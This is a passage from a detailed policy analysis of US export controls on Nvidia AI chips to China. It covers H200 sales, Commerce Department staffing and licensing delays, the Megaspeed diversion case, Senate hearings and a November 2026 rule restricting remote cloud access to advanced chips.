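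The promise about factory capacity would be especially hard to check. In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese customers that it planned to add H200 production capacity, according to Reuters. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia said it was experiencing supply constraints. To judge whether the H200s displaced better chips for Americans, BIS would need to know how TSMC and its suppliers could otherwise have used that capacity, and only the companies know that in any detail.

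China also influenced export controls through trade talks. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any business at least half owned by listed companies, which closed an easy way around the list. It suspended that rule less than two months later because of negotiations with Beijing. Miller & Chevalier saw a wider shift during this period from using export controls mainly for national security to using them as a tool of foreign policy. That is a problem for safety advocates even if no company opposes them, because a President can trade away a control he regards as a bargaining chip.

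### Do chip sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia's main argument for selling to China is that customers who build on its chips and software will keep buying from it, leaving less business for Huawei. Kress told analysts in August 2025 that American AI technology could be "the world's standard if we race and compete globally". According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, some officials similarly concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead.

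Opponents reply that China gains computing power as soon as it installs the chips, while any loss to Huawei would come later, if at all. Former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger told Congress that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)). FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) argues that even small sales pose a serious risk. The amounts could be large. If Beijing released 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, they would add about a third to ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute physically inside China.

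For the dependence argument to work, the H200s would also have to replace Huawei's chips. But Huawei already sells all the chips it can make, so until its output catches up with demand, most imported chips would add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

Beijing can also prevent the dependence that Nvidia describes. In December 2025, Chinese officials considered requiring companies to buy a set proportion of domestic chips with every H200. By July 2026, they reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and to favor Chinese processors for running models. That policy would use American chips where Huawei's are weakest and reserve the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. Within days of the H200 announcement in December 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the chip and outfoxing the American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200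 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. The unofficial price of an H200 server tripled in the year to October 2026. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. So Nvidia can keep Chinese customers on its software without selling them the H200, though its weaker products also add to China's compute.

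Dependence on American chips could help AI safety if Washington used the threat of a cutoff to enforce an agreement on dangerous AI. The threat would be limited because chips keep working for years after delivery, so a cutoff would only stop a buyer from adding more. Buyers who expect a cutoff can also stockpile, as Chinese companies did with foreign memory chips before the 2024 controls. Washington would also have to save its leverage for this purpose, whereas in 2025 it restored access to the H20 as part of a trade truce.

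## Staffing, the license backlog and the Megaspeed investigation

A limit on chip sales works only if BIS staff notice when a buyer breaks it and their superiors let them act. By 2026 both were in doubt. BIS was taking much longer to process license applications than it had in 2023, and it went more than 13 months without adding a company to the Entity List. Since 2024 it had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but it did not list the company until November 23, 2026.

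Former officials blame both the loss of experienced colleagues and the people in charge. More funding from Congress can fix a staff shortage, but it does little about leaders who don't want to use their powers.

### The size of the bureau

According to GAO, BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, and its funding roughly doubled, rising by $97 million. Little of the recent growth was for AI chips. About 60 percent of the extra money came in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent it mainly on controls against Russia and on a new office that protects American communications and information technology from risky foreign suppliers.

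AP's *US Effort to Curb China's and Russia's Access to Advanced Computer Chips* (2024) describes the budget, then about $191 million, as essentially flat since 2010 after inflation. This seems inconsistent with GAO's figures, because prices rose by only about a third between 2013 and 2024. The Senate investigation that AP was reporting on also found that BIS had only 11 export control officers to check on buyers abroad, was short of Chinese speakers and China experts, and relied too much on chip makers to follow the rules voluntarily.

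Nobody has worked out how many people BIS needs. It last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016. GAO recommended a new long-term plan in June 2025, and Commerce agreed. But in December Commerce told GAO it did not intend to respond further to the recommendations.

BIS has nevertheless requested 290 more export enforcement agents in its fiscal 2027 budget, according to RedState, a conservative news site. The bureau employs fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, so the request would more than double the force. Congress had raised the bureau's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026 but was still considering the additional agents in late November.

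RedState also relayed a report in The Atlantic that Commerce had moved some of these agents to Secretary Howard Lutnick's personal security detail, typically three or four at a time. Commerce acknowledged the temporary assignments and said Lutnick faced an unusually high number of credible threats. Four agents are about 2 percent of the force, and equal to a third of the number BIS has abroad.

The loss of experts probably did more damage. Two of the most senior export control officials, Matthew Borman and Eileen Albanese, left in February 2025, the month Lutnick took over. Former officials critical of Lutnick told CBS News, in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, that up to 50 skilled people had followed over the next year and a half, including the bureau's main expert on chips. CBS also found that a registry of senior federal employees listed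 three important jobs as vacant: the chief of staff and the principal deputies for export administration and for enforcement. Commerce did not respond to CBS's request for comment.

### Checks that nobody made

After some exports leave the United States, BIS sends an officer to confirm that the buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers 642 of these checks in China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. The two received 9.3 million exports in those years, so BIS chose about one in 14,600 to check. Most of those exports were probably ordinary goods that didn't need inspection, so the rate is less alarming than it sounds.

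BIS's handling of the checks it did choose is more worrying. The auditors found 99 still open in the bureau's tracking system. Officers had not made the visit in 23 cases. Specialists had failed to close the other 76 on time, and half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, BIS had left the Chinese companies from 13 unsatisfactory checks off its watch list and had not opened preliminary investigations in five cases.

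The 23 missed checks involved goods worth only $1.75 million, about the price of six H200 servers in China, so the audit doesn't show that BIS overlooked large shipments of AI chips. It is more useful for understanding why enforcement fails. The inspector general blamed poor management oversight rather than a lack of officers. The tracking system sent no reminders, so supervisors had to look through files one at a time, and managers learned of the overdue checks from the auditors. Extra officers could make more visits, but BIS would also have to keep track of those visits. It accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations for better tracking.

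### The slowdown in licensing

In fiscal 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 license applications, 20 percent fewer than its annual average for 2019 to 2023. The average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Senator Warren cited these figures in a July letter to Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

The two changes together imply a growing queue. If applications come in and go out at a steady rate, then:

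applications in progress = applications processed per year × average days ÷ 365

For 2023, with nearly 38,000 applications, this gives about 4,000 in progress at any time, and for 2025 about 5,200. The true number was probably higher, because an average for finished applications leaves out those still waiting. Warren cited reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely, despite the 90-day limit.

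Warren suggested that staff losses had contributed, and wrote that Commerce had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. But that figure covers the whole department, which also includes the Census Bureau and the National Weather Service. If 50 people left BIS, they would equal about 9 percent of its funded positions in 2024. Losing the most experienced 9 percent could easily slow down the rest, especially on technical questions about chips.

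The other explanation is that Kessler himself caused delays. Warren cited reports that he was stalling applications while he reviewed large numbers of documents, and one of his former employees told CBS News, "He made everything go through him." BIS processes around 120 applications each working day, and even a fraction of those would be too many for one person who also runs the bureau. He may have had good reasons to look closely at some, since one license can cover thousands of AI chips.

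The timing suggests that decisions by the new leadership started the slowdown and that losing experts then made it harder to recover. Warren's letter cites stories in Export Compliance Daily about a licensing backlog during a policy review in February 2025 and a renewed pause in April. Most of the departures that former officials described came later, over the 18 months to November 2026. Too little information is public to say how many of the 24 extra days each cause accounts for. Warren asked Kessler whether he was personally reviewing applications and whether reduced staffing explained the delays.

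The license backlog did not help AI safety. Delays can keep chips out of foreign data centers for a while, but the backlog also held up routine business, and some companies lost sales while they waited. A safety advocate would want BIS to closely examine the few applications that involve large amounts of compute and approve the rest quickly. Exporters who lose money because of arbitrary delays are also more likely to oppose new controls.

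Warren also asked whether the committees that settle disputes between agencies were still meeting regularly. The Defense Department's power to contest a license depends on these meetings. If the Operating Committee doesn't meet, an objection can delay a sale but can't lead to a formal decision against it.

### More than a year without a new listing

BIS added 463 entries to the Entity List in 2022 and 465 in 2023. In March 2025, early in Lutnick's term, it added 80 organizations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and subsidiaries of the Chinese server maker Inspur, according to Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*. After October 9, 2025, it added no others until it listed Megaspeed.

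Accounts of this gap differ. CBS News, which cited the Federal Register for the October date, reported that BIS had last gone a full year without an addition in 2008. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* put the gap at 18 months, which can't be right if the last additions were in October 2025. The gap was 410 days, or about 13 and a half months. Warren's letter is also inconsistent, since she asked in one place why there had been only four additions in 2026 but wrote elsewhere that there had been none and that BIS had issued four Federal Register updates.

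A staff shortage might reduce 465 listings to 200, but not to zero. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. It feared raising tensions with China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. The timing fits that explanation, because BIS also suspended its rule on companies owned by listed firms in November 2025 as part of negotiations with Beijing.

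The pause matters for safety because the Entity List is BIS's most direct way to act against a particular AI developer. Officials could propose listing a Chinese laboratory that released a model that was dangerous if misused, or that repeatedly ignored evidence that its models were unsafe. From October 2025, any such proposal would have had to wait for a better moment in the trade talks.

### Megaspeed before November 2026

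Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming company and grew into the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. It described itself as an official Nvidia cloud partner. Renting computing power to Chinese customers from data centers outside China was still mostly legal, so the case depends largely on whether the company's chips stayed where they were supposed to be.

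MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarizes the official chronology, which the Commerce and Justice departments gave in a joint statement. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. Justice later took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the departments did not say when.

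Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed, one of its biggest customers in the region, in June 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later testified that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, made this decision after some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang also said he had learned of the government's investigation in 2024, which was at least five months before Nvidia stopped the sales.

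A company's no-sell list binds only that company. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025 and asked whether Nvidia's ban covered its subsidiaries. If BIS had put Megaspeed on the Entity List that summer, anyone who supplied it with controlled American goods, including server makers and resellers, would have needed a license.

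What happened next is less clear. In August 2025 Nvidia contacted the Commerce investigators directly to ask for a meeting. According to a Commerce official, Nvidia told them Kessler had authorized the contact. Nvidia said it regularly consults officials about regulations, and BIS said it conducted enforcement "strictly by the book" (Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?*). The Justice Department later asked the Commerce agents to pause their work, according to a New York Times report cited by RedState.

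A pause of this kind can be routine, because prosecutors often don't want two teams approaching the same witnesses. But it does not explain why Commerce left Megaspeed off the Entity List. Concern about alerting the suspects would not explain it either, because Megaspeed knew it was a suspect. By then agents had interviewed its chief executive, and in October 2025 the New York Times reported on the investigation.

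Singapore's authorities had sought American help in tracing shipments of servers, but two people familiar with the case said the US government had provided limited cooperation.

### The scandal and the listing

The case became a political crisis in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, after what The Straits Times called revelations of an affair with Alice Huang. Some US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China has called the accusation groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion. Megaspeed said she had left the company in August 2025.

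The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay. He told CNBC that "Treasury, War, USTR, and State" had favored listing Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). War is the administration's name for the Defense Department, and USTR is the US Trade Representative.

Bessent's claim is striking because a majority of the End-User Review Committee can add a company to the list. If Treasury took part, it could have joined State and Defense to outvote Commerce and Energy. Without Treasury, State and Defense would have had only two of the four votes, one short of a majority. The US Trade Representative isn't a member of the committee.

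But Commerce controls when a proposal reaches the committee. If Commerce never circulated one, the other agencies had nothing to vote on or appeal. Bessent didn't say whether a vote had taken place. Either way, the agencies that wanted a listing could not get one for months, even though the committee's rules seem to favor additions.

In their joint statement on November 17, the Commerce and Justice departments praised Lutnick and cited 17 people charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations. They did not explain why Commerce had left Megaspeed off the list. Commerce's inspector general opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced computing chips on November 20, according to RedState. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *OAE FY 2026 Work Plan* already included a review of BIS's oversight of chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

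Commerce finally listed Megaspeed on November 23, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang the same day, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

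Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls. Officials do not need to prove a violation to list a company, and when Commerce listed Megaspeed, neither department had announced charges against it.

### How much Megaspeed bought

The published estimates of Megaspeed's purchases range from less than $5 billion to $13 billion:

| Estimate | What it covers | Reported by |
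|---|---|---|
| At least $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported from 2023 to November 2025 | Bloomberg, cited by Head Topics |
| More than $4.8 billion | Advanced Nvidia chips that Megaspeed bought from June 2024 | The Straits Times |
| At least $7.5 billion | Nvidia chips that allegedly reached Chinese companies from 2023 through firms linked to Alice Huang | The Information, cited by CBS News |
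| Up to $13 billion | Nvidia servers that Megaspeed bought | CBS News, from unnamed records |

Some of these figures could be true at the same time, because they cover different companies and periods. The $7.5 billion is also an estimate from people close to Alice Huang of what reached China, while the other figures count purchases or imports, some of which may have stayed in Southeast Asia. The $13 billion is hardest to assess, because CBS News did not say which records it used.

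Commerce asked Nvidia for the sales records, so it should be able to settle the question, but no official total appears to have been published. The only relevant company filings in the press coverage show that Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024. That figure covers assets rather than purchases, and Speedmatrix is only one of the companies. But a cloud company's assets are usually mostly servers, so the group had probably bought a great many chips before Lutnick took office.

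At the late-2025 price of H200 servers in mainland China, about $37,500 per chip, $4.6 billion would buy roughly 120,000 chips and $13 billion would buy roughly 350,000. Megaspeed probably paid less than Chinese buyers, so the same money would have bought it more chips. Even 120,000 is more than twice the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a typical country for three years.

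### What the listing covers

Suppliers now need a license to send Megaspeed anything covered by US export controls, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The license requirement also makes it harder for the company to get spare parts for its existing servers, but it does not recover chips that have gone to China.

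McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia's AI processors. TSMC makes nearly all of these processors in Taiwan, and an ordinary Entity List entry covers foreign-made goods only if they already fall under US export rules. For some Chinese companies, BIS adds a designation called Footnote 4, which extends the restriction to more goods made with American technology, but it did not do so for Megaspeed. McGuire thought the omission could be either a mistake or a deliberate attempt to limit the listing's effect.

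Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that another foreign direct product rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made. The listing therefore applies to an H200 from Taiwan. This reading seems better, but it leaves weaker foreign-made chips uncovered, and Chinese companies have been ordering those in large numbers.

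The listing also came too late to change much for the most powerful chips. Four days earlier, BIS had begun requiring licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as part of its new rule on remote access. Companies with American headquarters could avoid this requirement, but Megaspeed could not, so the listing mainly made BIS less likely to grant a license. In mid-2025, when many sales in the region did not need a license, the listing would have created a new requirement.

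### Claims that Commerce blocked other cases

CBS News reported in early December that, according to four people familiar with Commerce's enforcement work, dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025. One of the four said there had been 50 or 60 such cases and that officials cut them back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Others said that Lutnick and Kessler had regularly prevented officers from examining foreign companies, and that investigators had become so frustrated that they began taking cases to the FBI.

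Lutnick's spokesman said any allegation that he had interfered in cases was "completely false". Nvidia did not respond to CBS's request for comment.

CBS's sources all spoke anonymously, so it is hard to tell how much each saw directly. An investigation can also end for ordinary reasons, such as weak evidence. A chief who spoke often with Nvidia's lawyers might have been pressing them for information. To show improper interference, the inspector general or Congress would need the case files and the reasons officials gave for closing them.

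Some of the account does fit other evidence. Bessent said on the record that Commerce had held out against four other agencies over Megaspeed, and the Federal Register shows the long pause in listings. Former officials told CBS that BIS officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that had received Nvidia chips, but that Commerce directors took no action. This evidence makes it more plausible that leaders discouraged enforcement, but doesn't establish why.

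The Supermicro case began at BIS, according to a former law enforcement official, before the Justice Department charged the company's co-founder with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. He denies the charges. If agents did take the case to the FBI because their superiors had stalled it, BIS staff were able to find a very large alleged smuggling operation but needed another agency to pursue it. The joint statement instead presented the six prosecutions as a success for both departments.

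One group of House Democrats is asking whether Nvidia influenced the Megaspeed investigation. Another is examining the financial interests of Lutnick's family, including about $310 million in Nvidia shares held in March 2026 by Cantor Fitzgerald, which his son chairs. Neither inquiry had established wrongdoing when Outlook India reported on them in November.

### The December hearings

Jensen Huang met with two House committees in a closed session on December 1, and Teter appeared before them the next day. Lawmakers said afterward that Teter had contradicted Huang. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, compared Nvidia's compliance controls to those of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

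Nvidia had long denied that smugglers were taking its most advanced chips to China, but on December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in public testimony, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said the smuggling happened several sales down the supply chain, where Nvidia could not control it, and that the company had found no proof against Megaspeed.

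Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed weakens the case for relying on companies to police their own sales, which was part of Commerce's approach when it dropped the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia has more information about its chips than BIS does, and it had a strong reason to investigate Megaspeed once it learned of the government's suspicions. Yet by Huang's account, Nvidia could not inspect everything it wanted to and was learning about some of Megaspeed's affiliates from the press.

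The senators were more interested in China than in AI safety. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, opened by calling AI development a race that the United States could not afford to lose (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Members of both parties wanted stricter enforcement to protect an American lead. Stricter enforcement would also help anyone trying to track large amounts of compute, but senators with that goal may well oppose limits on American developers.

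Some senators also called for a subpoena to make Lutnick testify. He had already agreed to appear before the committee on December 17, according to RedState's *Lutnick Accused of Helping Nvidia Chip Smuggling Probes Die on His Watch* (2026).

### What more staff would have changed

With more agents, Commerce might have moved faster at the start of the Megaspeed case. It opened the case in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025, a delay of at least four months that began under Biden. More staff in Southeast Asia could also have inspected the chips themselves. At eight chips per server, 120,000 chips would fill about 15,000 servers, and a small team with access to the data centers could compare a sample of serial numbers with Nvidia's records. This is far easier than tracing thousands of small electronic parts through shell companies, so a few dozen well-placed inspectors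 could meaningfully improve AI chip enforcement.

Agents would still have needed permission to enter, and somebody would have had to act on what they found. The listing came 17 months after the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed. By then Commerce had interviewed the chief executive and requested the sales records, and other agencies wanted to act. A listing required a vote and a notice in the Federal Register, neither of which takes many people.

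The listing is the strongest evidence that staffing was not the main obstacle. BIS published it ten days after Bessent complained on television, presumably with about the same staff as a month earlier. A criminal case against Megaspeed may take years and many more investigators, but the Entity List exists partly to let officials act on a serious risk before they can prove a crime.

The 290 extra agents would help safety advocates most by finding out who has large amounts of compute. They would also help if the United States joined an international agreement to limit training, which would require inspecting data centers abroad. But a bigger bureau could still avoid listing a dangerous developer if doing so threatened a trade deal. Warren, who will chair the Senate Banking Committee from January 2027, and the Republican senator Jim Banks want more congressional oversight of major export-control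 decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China's access*.

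## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

On November 19, 2026, four days before Commerce listed Megaspeed, BIS began restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries, which it had mostly left alone. ChinaTalk estimated that such rentals supplied more than a third of China's AI compute, so the new rule could affect the compute gap more than anything BIS had done since 2022. But the rule rests on a disputed reading of BIS's powers, and BIS publicly said that other parts of the government had written it.

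### When a supplier needs a license

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5, or to companies with owners there. The group contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran, but the rule's main target is China. A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the data center provides, or will provide, such computing power. BIS will decide applications case by case.

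The threshold is 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 servers of eight chips each. Four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips are enough to cross the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer order more than twice as much every year without a license.

This is also very little computing power for frontier training. At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would take more than a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations used to train Meituan's LongCat 2.0, and over ten years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese company that stays under the threshold can still refine a model or run one for customers, but it can't train a leading model from scratch in that data center.

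If a Norwegian operator rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, its suppliers need a license for every advanced chip they send to that data center, including chips meant for Norwegian customers. If BIS refuses the licenses, the operator could lose much more than the Alibaba contract.

### Linked sites, changes of use and customer records

BIS adds up the computing power at linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two such sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies would together exceed the threshold.

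The rule also covers chips after delivery. If the Norwegian company bought its chips for local customers and leased 1,000 of them to Alibaba two years later, it would need a license, even though no chip had moved. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale. WilmerHale found no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies.

Suppliers have to show that they checked a data center's customers, and BIS expects them to obtain the data center's own records on those customers, including whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A supplier that ships without a license must also warn the recipient that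 a later change of use could require one, according to National Law Review.

These checks extend to the customers' own clients. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule covers customers who train or provide models for companies from restricted countries. A Norwegian operator that rents chips to a startup in London would have to find out who the startup's models are for.

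BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. The data center must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. For example, ByteDance could rent chips to rank videos but not to generate them.

The table shows how the main provisions would apply, assuming that Chinese companies use less than half of the data center's computing power:

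| Arrangement | License needed under the new data center control? |
|---|---|
| Alibaba rents 700 H100s in Norway | No |
| Alibaba rents 1,000 H100s in Norway | Yes |
| Alibaba rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites | Yes |
| ByteDance rents 1,000 H100s in Norway only to recommend videos | No, but the exporter must report it |
| Alibaba rents 100,000 H100s in Texas | No |
| A British developer rents 100,000 H100s in Norway for its own models | No |

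The Texas case needs no license because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. This is a strange result for a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips.

### Operators that already have Chinese customers

Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions." BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, so at that speed an operator that applied after December 17 would miss the deadline.

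BIS did not explain this requirement well. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. An operator that bought its chips legally and has changed nothing might reasonably ask what it would be violating. But most operators will eventually want newer chips, so the threat of losing access to them may be enough to make operators comply.

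### Five countries and foreign chip factories

A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. It applies regardless of the chips' intended use because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license under this provision, but a Malaysian competitor would need one. Microsoft would still need to monitor how much of that capacity it rented to Chinese companies.

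The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for not giving evidence for each country. Other evidence, including the mismatch in Malaysia's trade statistics and the Megaspeed case, supports the choice of Malaysia and Singapore, but much less is public about Brazil.

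Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar license requirement for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved companies. It also covers a change aimed at chip designers. Chinese companies have had advanced chips made at factories abroad, and BIS has now narrowed the ways those factories can show that a chip falls outside the controls. The change also affects designers in some US partner countries. Those based in Israel can no longer qualify as "authorized", so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

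### Does BIS have the authority?

For years BIS told cloud companies that it did not regulate renting out computing power. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives the results of a calculation.

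BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand ECRA so that the government could restrict foreign adversaries' use of technology through the cloud. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. It had not become law by November 18. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. BIS's support for the bill is a problem for the new rule because it suggests BIS thought it needed more authority from Congress.

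The rule is meant to avoid the problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental service. This approach is convincing for new shipments, because ECRA clearly covers exports and BIS has long required licenses based on what a buyer will do with a product, as it did for Chinese supercomputers in 2022.

The argument is weaker for an operator that already owns its chips and signs a new customer. BIS says the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a transfer within a foreign country. But the operator keeps the chips, and under BIS's earlier reasoning the customer receives nothing that the regulations cover. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. A court could uphold the license requirement for new shipments and still reject the one for new customers.

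BIS also claimed that some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023. Its October 2023 rule required a license to send advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this covers chips for a data center where a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the compute.

BIS's argument has some merit, since the chips in a data center built for a single Chinese tenant can naturally be described as being for that tenant. But BIS had not said so clearly. In May 2025 it described training models for Chinese companies at rented data centers as a red flag for possible weapons or military intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A year later, BIS told bona fide data center operators who otherwise followed the regulations that they did not have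 to stop (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Companies that read these statements alongside the older opinions had good reason to think that renting was legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

Nvidia seems to have applied a similar standard just before the rule came out. In early November it told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The new threshold is far stricter for large sites. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard would have let Chinese companies use 49,000 of them, while the rule lets them use about 760 before the license requirement applies.

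### A rule written by other agencies

BIS announced the rule in a press release dated November 15, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President. Agencies often draft rules together, but they rarely say publicly that others wrote a rule they issued.

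Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called BIS's attempt to distance itself from the rule unprecedented. He thought it might indicate a breakdown in how the government coordinates export controls, and said the public disagreements sent a confusing signal to businesses, allies and China. The rule was nevertheless issued in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

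The wording followed weeks of argument within the administration. *The Chip Is Out of the Bag*, by Greg Simon, formerly Vice President Al Gore's chief domestic policy adviser, summarizes press accounts of the dispute. According to Axios, Trump authorized a crackdown on companies diverting Nvidia's chips after four senior officials argued for it, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick was the only holdout. Lutnick reportedly feared that new restrictions would start a trade war with China. Axios and the New York Times reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent confronted him in the White House Situation Room, which Commerce denies.

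Simon had represented Gore in the 1990s, when the government repeatedly refused to let software companies export their strongest encryption. He thought officials then could refuse exports and enforce the refusal. He described Lutnick's delay over chips as "a veto nobody gave him." Simon is a Democratic critic relying on other people's reporting, but the press release generally supports the account that Treasury and the White House bypassed a reluctant Commerce Department.

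Officials outside BIS could write the rule, but they can't easily administer it. BIS will process the applications, set the license conditions and investigate violations. Treasury isn't one of the three departments that review license applications, so Bessent would have no formal say over whether BIS lets a data center in Malaysia keep a Chinese customer. The Defense Department could object to that license, but it couldn't make BIS look for data center operators that never applied for one.

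### What the rule does for AI safety

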